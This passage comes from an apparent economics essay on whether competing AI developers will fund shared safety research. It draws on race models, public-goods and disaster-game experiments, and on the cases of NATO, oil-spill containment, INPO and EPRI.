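Faster safety progress has a more encouraging effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where, as described earlier, disaster is possible only above a safe level of capability. Let g be the speed at which that level rises, as a fraction of the fastest speed at which a firm can develop. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate b. If the risk is constant anywhere above the safe level, lasting restraint is possible once that risk reaches

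(1 − g) × (a − b),

and a permanent race is possible only while the risk is no higher than

(1 − g) × a.

The term 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing instead of staying at the safe level. If both firms race, each unit of extra progress is worth a − b to each firm. A firm whose rival will race regardless loses the full a for each unit it gives up, so the risk of disaster must be higher to make that firm slow down. The table uses a = 2, b = 1 and a disaster risk of 0.3 a year.

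| Speed of safety progress | Restraint can last if the risk is at least | Racing can last if the risk is at most | Result when the risk is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of top speed | 0.5 | 1.0 | Firms race |
| 80% of top speed | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either can last |
| 90% of top speed | 0.1 | 0.2 | Firms hold back |

The two models give different results mainly because their assumptions about danger differ. One model has a safe level, so a firm can avoid all risk by developing only as fast as safety research allows. Faster safety research lets the firm go faster while staying safe, so it gives up less by holding back, while the penalty for exceeding the safe level stays the same. Gan's model has no safe level. Every advance carries some risk, which safety knowledge reduces by a proportion. With more safety knowledge, a firm still gives up as much by holding back, but doing so removes less danger.

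The models also give firms different choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, so each can hold back as long as the other does and threaten to race if the other speeds up. In Gan's model, developers choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't make such threats.

In the earlier condition for paying, r was the amount by which shared research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. What matters to a leading developer is the reduction that remains after rivals have adjusted their speed. A leader with a $300 billion stake would value a fall of 12 points at $36 billion and a fall of 9 points at $27 billion, so if Gan is right, a developer that ignored its rivals' response would overvalue the research by about a third. It could instead undervalue the research if Fudenberg and Koh are right, because a modest improvement might turn a race into lasting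 restraint.

Which model fits better probably depends on the research. A method that reliably shows that a certain level of capability is safe would help create the kind of threshold that Fudenberg and Koh assume. A training technique that makes models somewhat less likely to misbehave is closer to a higher yield in Gan's model. Nobody can yet identify a level of advanced capability that carries no risk of catastrophe, so it seems prudent to expect developers to offset some of the benefit of today's methods by developing AI faster.

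Even so, shared research compares well with restraint by one company. The developer that almost stopped its capability research lowered the risk by 18 points but gave up nearly all its chance of winning the prize. If a published method raised every developer's yield by a quarter, the risk would fall by 9 points, and the publisher could stay in the race. Gan did not model publication, and a single method might raise the yield by far less than a quarter. But the comparison may explain why a company that refuses to slow down alone might still give away safety research.

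### Waiting for a rival's experience

Developers can also learn about safety from a rival's release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy a new AI system now or to test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe. Since developers build their systems in similar ways, each firm can also learn something about its own system from the other's deployment. The firm that deploys first keeps more than half of the market if its system proves safe.

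The table applies their formulas to two invented cases. In each case, the two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe. A firm that has the market to itself earns $100 million in each of two periods if its system is safe, and loses $100 million before withdrawing the product if it is unsafe. Two firms that deploy together share the gain or loss. In the first case, the chance that the systems are unsafe is 55 percent, an early firm keeps 90 percent of the market, and private testing catches every unsafe system. In the second, the chance is 60 percent, an early firm keeps 60 percent of the market, and testing catches three-quarters of unsafe systems.

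| What the firms do | First case: expected profit | Second case: expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both deploy now | $17.5 million each | $10 million each |
| One deploys, one waits | $30.5 million and $4.5 million | $4 million and $16 million |
| Both wait | $22.5 million each | $6.9 million each |

The first case is the race that critics of the industry fear. Each firm does better by deploying now, whatever the other does, so both deploy and earn $17.5 million each. If both had waited for the test, each would have earned $22.5 million.

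The second case is a free-rider problem like those Olson described. Both firms benefit from experience with a deployed system, but the firm that deploys first bears the early risk and earns only $4 million, while the firm that waits earns $16 million. Each firm therefore waits, and together they earn about $14 million instead of the $20 million they would have earned if one had gone first. Better tests make waiting more worthwhile for the firms as a group, but a firm that fears losing the market may still deploy. As testing improves, the likely mistake can therefore change from waiting too long to deploying too soon.

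Shared safety research might make that second mistake more likely in one way. If every developer used the same published method, their systems would be more likely to succeed or fail together. Choi and colleagues find that such similarity encourages premature deployment, because a firm with a safe system can expect to face a safe rival later, so it has more to gain by taking the market first. A shared method would have to reduce the risk enough to offset this effect.

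The model's results apply better to ordinary failures than to the worst ones. In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and suffer no further harm. A rival can learn from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice and goes offline a week later. But it could make little use of lessons from a catastrophe that ended the industry, so developers that want to prevent one have to produce most of the knowledge before anything goes wrong.

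### When one company's safety work serves many others

Some safety work has many users because one company supplies a model that others build products on. In Tsoy's model, described earlier, the supplier may still do too little, because it pays for safety training first and negotiates a fee with each customer afterwards. Suppose better training costs $120 million and is worth $10 million to each of 20 customers. A supplier that can charge for half the benefit would collect $100 million, less than the cost, so it would not do the training, even though the customers would gain $200 million. The customers would be willing to pay more as a group, but they can't do so when each negotiates separately.

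With 30 customers, the same supplier would collect $150 million and go ahead. Tsoy likewise finds that the return on the supplier's safety work grows with the number of firms that use its model. A developer with more customers can therefore have more reason to invest in safety, though more rivals may reduce its share of the benefit. A subsidy to the supplier, funded by a tax on the companies that benefit, could also close the gap. However, Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller, more frequent errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice. Customers will pay a supplier more readily to prevent these errors than to prevent a disaster that would affect them whichever supplier they used.

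Few models treat shared safety investment as a choice that developers make. Young (2025) does so in *Who's Driving?* and assumes a network effect, in which shared investments become more valuable as more developers take part. Young argues that this allows arrangements in which each developer does better by cooperating, whatever the others do. New entrants would then strengthen the case for contributing. The assumption is plausible for a shared system for reporting dangerous failures, which is more informative when more developers report to it, but less plausible for a training method that works as well for one developer as for ten.

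## Laboratory experiments on privileged groups and shared disasters

The race models assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. People playing for real money in a laboratory often behave differently, even when one of them has reason to pay for everyone.

### A privileged player in a group of three

In the standard public-goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to give to the fund. A kept token is worth one token to its owner. A token in the fund pays a fixed return to each member of the group, including those who gave nothing. A player who starts with e tokens, gives g of them and has a return of a ends the round with

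e − g + a × G,

where G is the total that the whole group gave. With a return of 0.5, giving a token costs the player half a token, but a group of three gains 1.5 tokens from it. With a return above one, the player profits from every token given, whatever the others do, and is therefore privileged in Olson's sense.

In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2009) compared privileged groups with ordinary ones. At the University of Amsterdam, 81 people played in groups of three for ten rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. In ordinary groups, every player received 0.5 tokens for each token anyone contributed. In privileged groups, one player chosen at random received 1.5 tokens and the other two received 0.5. A token contributed in a privileged group therefore produced 2.5 tokens for the group. The contribution was 40 percent of that value, and the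 privileged player received 60 percent of it.

In half of the sessions, after seeing what everyone had given, players could also punish each other by spending one token to take three from another player. The table gives the average number of tokens contributed per round.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged player | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| Each other player in a privileged group | 4.5 | 9.3 |
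| Each player in an ordinary group | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| Whole privileged group | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| Whole ordinary group | 12.6 | 47.2 |

Without punishment, the privileged player gave most of the tokens, as Olson would expect, and privileged groups raised twice as much as ordinary ones. Part of that difference may come from the design, because the privileged player's extra return made the fund more valuable to the group. A merger of two AI developers, by contrast, would only combine existing stakes.

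Privileged players still kept about 15 percent of their tokens and lost half a token of profit for each one they kept. They gave less after rounds in which the others had given little, which Reuben and Riedl interpret as an attempt to discipline the others. Olson doubted that the largest member could usefully threaten to stop paying. These players apparently tried it, and it didn't work. By the last round, the groups were giving about 20 tokens, the amount they would have given if the privileged player had paid everything and the others nothing.

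The other players gave an average of 4.5 tokens, almost the same as players in ordinary groups, even though someone else in their group had a reason to pay. However, this game is a poor test of whether a leader's spending displaces its rivals'. The twentieth token does as much good as the first, so a large gift from one player doesn't change the others' incentives. In the earlier example with steps of research, the runner-up bought nothing because the leader had already bought the most valuable steps.

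Punishment raised contributions much more in ordinary groups than in privileged ones. Ordinary groups ended up giving more on average, but with only six groups of each kind, the difference in totals was not statistically significant. Players with a return of 0.5 gave significantly less in privileged groups than in ordinary ones, perhaps because of what they could earn.

| What a privileged group does | Each ordinary player earns | The privileged player earns |
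|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 20 | 20 |
| Only the privileged player gives everything | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone gives everything | 30 | 90 |

Once the privileged player is giving everything, the other two gain nothing by contributing, even if both do. All the extra money goes to the privileged player. In an ordinary group, by contrast, full cooperation raises everyone's earnings from 20 to 30 tokens. Players who had given nothing and were then punished raised their contributions about twice as much in ordinary groups as in privileged ones. The privileged players also punished others with little regard for who had given least. If a leading AI developer stood to receive most of the benefit of safety research, its rivals might likewise resist pressure to contribute because they would gain little by doing so.

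### Whether others follow a leader who gains by giving

A leader's contribution might still encourage others by example. Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2011), in *Leading with(out) sacrifice*, tested two kinds of team in which one player had a stronger incentive to give than the rest. This strong player lost some money by giving in one kind of team, as with a return of 0.9, and profited in the other, as with a return of 1.2. They found that the other players were more inclined to cooperate when the strong player was making a sacrifice.

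This weakens the hope that a privileged developer will both pay for safety research and inspire its rivals to pay. The stronger its own reasons for publishing the research, the less its rivals may see publication as a favour to return. A developer that gave up an obvious commercial advantage by publishing might set a better example, but it would have less reason to publish.

The source of the leader's advantage may also affect contributions. In *Heterogeneity and Cooperation in Privileged Groups* (2012), unequal valuations of the public good reduced contributions compared with groups that had no privileged member, while unequal ability to produce it increased them. A more capable player produces more for everyone with each token, whereas the extra gain from valuing the good more goes only to the player who values it. Rivals might therefore contribute more when the leading developer has an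 unusually productive safety team than when it has more to lose.

### Groups of up to 100

Most public-goods experiments use groups of four to ten people, so they provide little evidence about Olson's claim that large groups fail. To test it in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 students could play together. Each student received €1.20 per round for ten rounds. No player was privileged, and in the largest groups a student who contributed a euro got back two or four cents.

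| Players | Return to each player | Share given in round 1 | Share given in round 10 | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Groups of 100 with the higher return gave almost as much as groups of eight, and adding players while holding the return constant slightly raised the share given. Weimann and colleagues concluded that Olson was wrong to expect large groups with tiny individual returns to provide almost nothing. That conclusion is fair for behaviour over ten rounds, but a player who cared only about money would have given nothing in any of these groups, even the groups of eight, so the experiment mainly measures goodwill and how long it lasts. By the last round, the large groups were giving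 less than 8 percent of their money, so a safety programme that took years would need something more durable than goodwill.

Adding players while keeping each player's return constant also makes the fund more valuable to the group, as when a new company brings its own stake to the industry. Fragmentation is closer to dividing the same total gain among more people. Weimann and colleagues ran enough versions of the game to compare the two cases.

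| Group's total gain from one euro given | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| €1.20 | 20 players gave 12.0% | 60 players gave 11.1% |
| €2.00 | 8 players gave 26.9% | 100 players gave 13.4% |
| €2.40 | 40 players gave 19.0% | 60 players gave 20.2% |
| €3.60 | 30 players gave 25.6% | 60 players gave 26.0% |

Between 20 and 60 players, dividing the gain more finely made almost no difference, but the groups of eight gave twice as large a share as the groups of 100. Weimann and colleagues think people give more when they can easily see that cooperation pays. They measure this by how far the return exceeds the group's break-even level, which is one divided by the number of players. This gap is 0.125 in the groups of eight and only 0.01 in the groups of 100.

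AI development has so few leading companies that even after a breakup, the group would be small by the standards of these experiments. The greater danger of fragmentation is that the industry would lose a member with reason to pay for safety research on its own. The experiments didn't test this, because none of their groups had such a member.

### Games with a common disaster

Players in public-goods games contribute to make money, whereas AI developers would be paying to avoid a loss that might never happen. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game with this kind of possible loss to study climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes how six players started with €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120 between them, each giving €0, €2 or €4 per round. They kept whatever they had not given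 if the group reached the target, and risked losing all of it if the group did not.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Each player keeps if all give €20 | Each player can expect if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, the groups that failed behaved sensibly, because protection cost more than it was worth. At 90 percent, half the groups failed even though success would have left each member five times better off. No player had the €120 needed to rescue the group alone, so these were intermediate groups in Olson's terms.

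A single player could still decide the outcome near the end. Suppose that in the last round the group is €4 short, nobody else will give any more, and one player has €20 left. Paying leaves that player with €16. Refusing leaves an expected €2 at a 90 percent risk of losing everything, €10 at 50 percent and €18 at 10 percent, so the player should pay at the two higher risks. A leading developer could be in a similar position if most of the work on a safety method were finished and only the last part lacked funding.

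Developers probably face a lower chance of catastrophe than 90 percent, but protection may also cost them a much smaller share of what they own than the half that players had to give up. If a developer with $300 billion at stake could spend $10 billion to remove a 10 percent risk of losing it all, it would pay about 3 percent of its value to avoid an expected loss of $30 billion. So the fact that all the groups facing a 10 percent risk failed is not a reason to expect the same of AI companies.

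A more troubling difference is that the players knew exactly how much they had to contribute to stay safe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that fear of crossing a known danger line made cooperation almost certain, even when players were unsure how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the line was, because players who can't tell whether their contribution is needed can hope that the group has already done enough. Nobody knows how much safety research would prevent an AI catastrophe. Research that located the danger more precisely might therefore make developers more willing to pay for other safety research.

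### Unequal players facing the same loss

Experiments with disaster games have found that poorer players contribute a disproportionate share. Olson's prediction that the small exploit the great implies the opposite, because wealthier players have more to lose. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six players started with amounts between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones gave up a larger fraction of their money. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor.

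One possible reason is that equal payments are easy to agree on. If all six players give €20, the group reaches €120, but the poorest player has nothing left and the richest still has €40. Olson's prediction concerns a member who can buy the good alone. When a group needs several contributors to reach a target, how they split the cost depends more on bargaining and on what people consider fair. A large AI developer might therefore pay a smaller share of the cost than its share of the benefit if the research were too expensive for it to fund alone.

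Inequality can also make a group less likely to reach its target, as Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) found in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. They gave players unequal amounts of money and a 50 percent chance of losing everything they had left if the group missed the target. In the groups that succeeded, the rich players tended to signal early that they would give more, and the differences in wealth shrank as the game went on. A leading developer that committed money before asking its rivals for any would follow the same pattern.

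Communication improved the players' chances. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar effect. Messages helped cooperative players keep giving when the group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

### A race between two players

Players in the disaster games do not compete for anything. Fernández Domingos and Han added competition but removed the shared disaster in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The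 player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The probability was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser did not face this risk, and neither player could harm the other by being careless.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people who generally disliked risk would choose Unsafe less often. The data supported neither prediction. The rules may explain why the first prediction failed. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and has only a small chance of losing it. That player's expected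 payoff is about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 when it is 90 percent. The reward for getting slightly ahead is so large that the maximum risk has little influence on the choice.

The findings that gave the paper its title came from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest is that players copied their rivals. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, their odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were 80 to 90 percent higher if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26 percent lower for each step they were ahead, but this was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out players' first moves. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, being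 ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

If companies copy each other's carelessness, a published method that made safe development faster could have benefits beyond its direct effect on each developer, because each careful move would remove a rival's reason to cut corners. The experiment did not test this, because players could not buy or share safety.

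Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven language models as the players and extended it to groups of up to five. The models could usually recall the rules but were often poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Changing how they had to give their answers could change their later choices, even though the game was the same. In races with three, four and five players, the effect of adding competitors differed from one model to another. These results are a poor guide to how AI companies behave, and they offer little support for the claim that races with more competitors are more reckless.

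### From students to companies

The players in Amsterdam earned an average of €13.76 for about an hour, and those in the large German groups earned about €15. Giving away an entire round's money in a group of 100 cost a student less than €1.20, whereas a board that gave away $300 million would have to justify it to investors. People's willingness to give when they get back less than they give is therefore the laboratory finding least likely to apply to companies.

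The privileged player's behaviour should carry over better to companies, because it does not depend on generosity. A company that expected to gain $1.50 from every dollar of shared research could justify the spending to its investors. It might also be less likely than a student to withhold profitable spending out of annoyance with free riders. But executives can only guess whether their return is above one, whereas the students knew theirs was 1.5.

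The students also lost nothing when other members of their group did well, whereas a developer can lose business by sharing research. The AI race experiment includes that rivalry but has no public good for the players to fund. An experiment closer to the AI case would let competitors in a race pay for safety that protected all of them.

People may also behave differently when they act on behalf of others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to contribute for them in a disaster game, and voted again after each game. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who steadily gave too little and so pushed the fairer representatives into making up almost all of the shortfall. Investors might likewise choose directors who leave the cost of safety research to other developers.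 The research could still get done if enough of those developers were unwilling to risk going without it.

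## What happened in alliances and other industries

Countries and companies have faced the same choice as the students in these experiments, but with far more money at stake and over decades rather than ten rounds. Four cases are especially relevant to AI developers: NATO, a company that oil producers set up to contain deep-sea spills, a safety institute that US nuclear operators run, and a research institute that US electric utilities fund. They differ in who paid, how much of the benefit the payers received, whether they could exclude others, and what governments did.

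### NATO and its largest member

Twelve countries founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in 1949 to deter a Soviet attack on any of them. Deterrence is close to a public good among allies. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) pointed out that once the alliance defended Germany and France, defending Belgium as well cost almost nothing. Excluding Belgium would also have made little sense, because its fall would have strengthened the enemy.

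Their model applies Olson's theory to countries. In the simplest version, the country that values defence most buys all it wants and the others buy nothing. If countries spend part of what their allies' defence saves them on more defence, the small ones contribute too, but less than in proportion to their size. Larger allies would therefore spend a bigger percentage of their income on defence than smaller ones.

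Olson and Zeckhauser tested this with 1964 figures for 14 members. They ranked the countries by national product and by the percentage of it they spent on defence, and found a statistically significant correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Differences in income per person did not seem to explain it. By their figures, the United States had 60 percent of the members' combined national product and paid 71 percent of their combined defence spending.

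This gap is smaller than the simplest version of the model predicts, since the other 13 countries still paid 29 percent. The correlation also depends heavily on individual countries. It falls to 0.36 without the United States, which is too low to be statistically significant for 13 countries, and rises to 0.73 without Portugal. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14, but it was fighting to keep its African colonies and spent 7.7 percent of its national product on defence, a larger share than any ally except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that troops Portugal raised for Angola could also strengthen NATO, which makes the added strength a joint product of a private national goal.

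They concluded from such cases that allies who distrust one another may keep larger forces, so an alliance can lose some unity without becoming weaker.

The United States could do little to make its allies pay more. It could not credibly threaten to disarm, because a Soviet conquest would be irreversible and would make the money saved worthless. A leading AI developer also could not credibly threaten to stop funding research to prevent a catastrophe, at least if its rivals believed that it took the danger seriously.

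### When allies split the bill

NATO members paid for shared depots and pipelines differently, with each country covering a negotiated percentage of whatever the alliance built. Olson argued that small members hold back because they would have to pay the full cost of anything they add. If he was right, they should have paid relatively more under this arrangement. The table compares members' shares in 1960, calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's figures.

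| Member | Combined national income | Combined military budgets | Shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.0% | 74.2% | 37.0% |
| United Kingdom | 8.8% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Denmark | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The pattern reversed for infrastructure spending. Across all 14 members, the correlation between a country's income and the percentage of that income it spent on infrastructure was −0.54. Norway's share of the infrastructure costs was about four times its share of the alliance's income.

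Cost sharing may not fully explain why the smaller countries paid such a large share. As Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged, the facilities were in continental Europe, where construction brought in foreign currency and the host country eventually owned them. The sums were also small enough for a minor ally to buy some prestige cheaply. These private benefits would have raised the smaller countries' payments even without the negotiated percentages, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. It does show that small members will pay a large share under some arrangements, which matters for any plan to have AI developers divide the cost of safety research.

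### Later studies of alliances

The original pattern has not held up well. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, used the same kind of rank correlation and found almost no evidence that rich allies bore a disproportionate share of the burden between 1999 and 2009, with the first sign of it appearing in 2010. Hillison (2009), in a doctoral dissertation, found a result closer to Olson's theory for military spending and for aircraft on NATO missions, where large members contributed at a higher rate. Troop contributions depended on the mix of private and public benefits that a country received.

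Evidence from beyond NATO weakens the case further. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley, 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's economy were free riding. A possible reason is that allies bargain. *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* (E-International Relations) reports that earlier studies disagree on whether alliances raise military spending, lower it or do neither. It argues that the effect depends on the alliance's terms and on what members demand of each other.

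The test itself also has a problem. *Free-riding in alliances* argues that large countries have wider military interests than small ones, so they would spend a bigger percentage of their income on defence even if nobody was free riding. The 1964 figures count all US military spending, including on forces in Asia. A study of AI developers would have the same problem. If the biggest company published the most safety research, the explanation might be Olson's logic, or it might just be how much research the company needed for its own products.

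Shared defence should have been easier to provide in NATO than shared safety research is in AI. NATO members are worse off when one of them falls, but an AI developer can gain customers when a rival fails.

### Containing oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Oil poured from BP's Macondo well for 87 days, until BP stopped it with a capping stack, a heavy assembly of valves that fits over a damaged well. Few capping stacks existed at the time, according to *Oil and Gas* (2012), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

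On 21 July, days after BP had capped the well, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to a system for containing future blowouts. Each would initially put in a quarter, according to *Oil groups form $1bn spill response unit* (McNulty, 2010). The four companies created the non-profit Marine Well Containment Company to own and run the system. BP and five others later joined, and GAO found that all ten members had equal ownership and votes. The ten members had together drilled about 70 percent of the Gulf's deepwater wells from 2007 through 2009.

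This was probably an intermediate group in Olson's terms. The ten members each drilled an average of 7 percent of the wells. If companies benefited in proportion to their wells, an average member would have gained from paying the full $1 billion only if the system was worth more than about $14 billion to the industry. It would have gained from paying a quarter of the cost if the system was worth more than about $3.6 billion. These thresholds were lower for the largest drillers, but none of them chose to pay for the system alone.

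Nobody knew what the system was worth, because it would save money only if another well blew out. Its effect on permission to drill was much more certain. The Department of the Interior had suspended some offshore drilling after the explosion, and *Oil Companies Plan Rapid Response System to Gulf Spills* (Mouawad, 2010) reported that the four companies planned the system partly to deflect efforts to stop or restrict drilling in the Gulf.

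The suspension ended in October. In November the regulator told companies that it would evaluate whether they could obtain and deploy equipment to contain a blowout. BOEMRE's *Approval Requirements for Activities That Involve the Use of a Subsea Blowout*, the regulator's guide to the rules, describes a lack of such equipment as the main deficiency it had found in companies' spill plans. The new company finished an interim system in February 2011, and Interior issued its first permit under the new guidance on February 28. In April the company's chief executive told Congress that the regulator had issued several permits to companies relying on the system (Massey 2011, *Testimony on “Gulf of Mexico”*).

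### A club with a regulator at the door

The containment system is a club good. Members have full access, while non-members can contract for it one well at a time for a fee. The Maritime Executive's *Marine Well Containment Company Establishes Membership* reports that non-members with such a contract could cite the system in their permit applications.

Without the regulator, it might have been hard to exclude operators that didn't pay. Industry representatives told GAO that companies would make all their equipment available if another disaster like Deepwater Horizon happened. An operator could have skipped the fee and still hoped for help in an emergency, since every oil company would want the leak stopped. But it would still have needed a contract to get a drilling permit. GAO reported that every operator permitted to drill under the November notice had one with the Marine Well Containment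 Company, a second group, or both.

Smaller producers formed much of that second group. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the report by the national commission that investigated the spill, explains that many independent companies worried about the cost of the large companies' system and access to it. They turned to Helix Energy Solutions, a marine contractor that offered less capacity for less money. BP had used Helix's equipment at Macondo. By 2012 the resulting consortium, HWCG, had 24 members. JPT, an oil industry magazine, describes a later agreement under which HWCG pays Helix an annual fee to keep its equipment available.

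The small companies did not exploit the large ones here, because they could not get a permit without paying somebody. HWCG gave them a cheaper option, and the industry ended up with two clubs. AI developers could share safety methods on similar terms, charging fees or requiring membership for access. That would bring in money but exclude any developer that did not join, and a careless outsider could still cause a catastrophe.

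Spending on containment also does not guarantee new knowledge. GAO found that the equipment was mostly existing technology that the industry had modified. The commission warned that neither group had made clear how much it would spend on research, and that neither system could handle every kind of blowout, such as one in which the rig collapses onto the well. AOG Digital's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project to Further Enhance* describes later investment in the larger companies' system.

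The government produced the part of this record that most resembles shared safety research. The Interior Department began work on a software tool that checks whether a well could withstand the pressure after a capping stack closes it, completed the tool with advice from the industry, and gave it to operators. Interior officials told GAO that companies had strengthened the design of a well at least 12 times because of the results.

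### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led US nuclear operators to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. A presidential commission had just told them to set and police their own standards of excellence. INPO inspects plants, evaluates training and shares lessons among plants. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that by 2010 it covered 104 reactors owned by 26 utilities and had a budget of $99 million.

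Each utility contributes in proportion to the number of reactors it owns, which came to about $950,000 a reactor. This is close to the arrangement Olson thought would let a group reach its own optimum. Suppose INPO could spend another $1 million on work worth $2 million to the industry. A utility with ten reactors would pay about $96,000 of the cost, and one with a single reactor would pay about $9,600. If each utility's benefit is also in proportion to its reactors, both would get back twice what they paid and would vote for the increase. If the utility with ten reactors had to pay the whole $1 million itself, it would lose about $800,000. The benefit may not be exactly proportional to the number of reactors, but no operator has to be large enough to pay alone.

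A contribution also does not guarantee that a plant is safe. Every two years, INPO sends each site a team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities. The full process takes five to six weeks. INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5, which leads to a shutdown. At a private annual meeting, INPO's president reads out every site's grade to the 26 chief executives, and any whose site received a 4 must explain why on the spot. *Changing Business as Usual* quotes one chief executive as saying that this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

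Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own jointly, charges lower premiums for sites with the best INPO grades. It expects operators to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. Its board would quickly consider ending the cover of any operator that left, and no operator has tried to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects plants itself, and INPO tells it about serious problems at a plant.

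The owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania faced all of these pressures. INPO's inspectors had reported serious problems there since 1984, including workers asleep on the job. When the owner failed to satisfy INPO, the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

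Peer pressure was therefore backed by an insurer that could withdraw cover and a regulator that could close the plant. The operators' common interest does not explain INPO's success by itself, because they had the same interest before 1979, when each utility operated in isolation, by one account in the commission's report.

INPO appears to have made nuclear plants safer. The commission points to fewer emergency shutdowns and a large fall in radiation exposure since the 1980s. But the regulator also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some INPO inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an institute funded by the industry can be impartial.

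INPO also keeps its knowledge within a club. It posts lessons on a private website with the plant's name removed, and reveals grades only to utilities' chief executives and site managers. Confidentiality may make operators more willing to admit mistakes. It also prevents outsiders from using the lessons or checking the work, so most of INPO's output would not count as shared safety research.

Oil companies considered copying INPO after Deepwater Horizon, and the commission recommended a similar institute. It also listed obstacles that AI developers would recognise. Companies might have to reveal commercial secrets to inspectors from rival firms, they would want assurance that cooperation did not break antitrust law, and their technology varies more and changes faster than nuclear technology. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes copying a different part of the nuclear model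 in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* A specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, would cover a few large developers against catastrophe. Trout expects no such insurer to appear without a government mandate.

### Electricity research before and after competition

Nuclear operators had a great advantage over AI developers when they founded INPO, because most US utilities were regional monopolies with regulated prices and could help one another without losing customers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities founded in the early 1970s, shows what can happen to pooled research when utilities have to compete.

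A blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965 had raised doubts about the grid, and some members of Congress wanted a federal research programme funded by a charge on electricity. The utilities set up their own institute instead. Membership was voluntary, and members paid dues roughly in proportion to their size. State regulators generally let utilities include the dues in the price of electricity, so customers bore most of the cost. A utility that stayed out could save its customers a little money but would rarely gain a commercial advantage.

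In the 1990s the federal government and many states began to open electricity markets to competition. EPRI's income fell sharply in the second half of the decade as members cut their dues or left. EPRI had offered members one large programme for a single payment, but it began letting them choose and fund the parts they wanted. Dues became more like a purchase, and general research became harder to fund because a member could pay for work on its own equipment and leave the rest to others.

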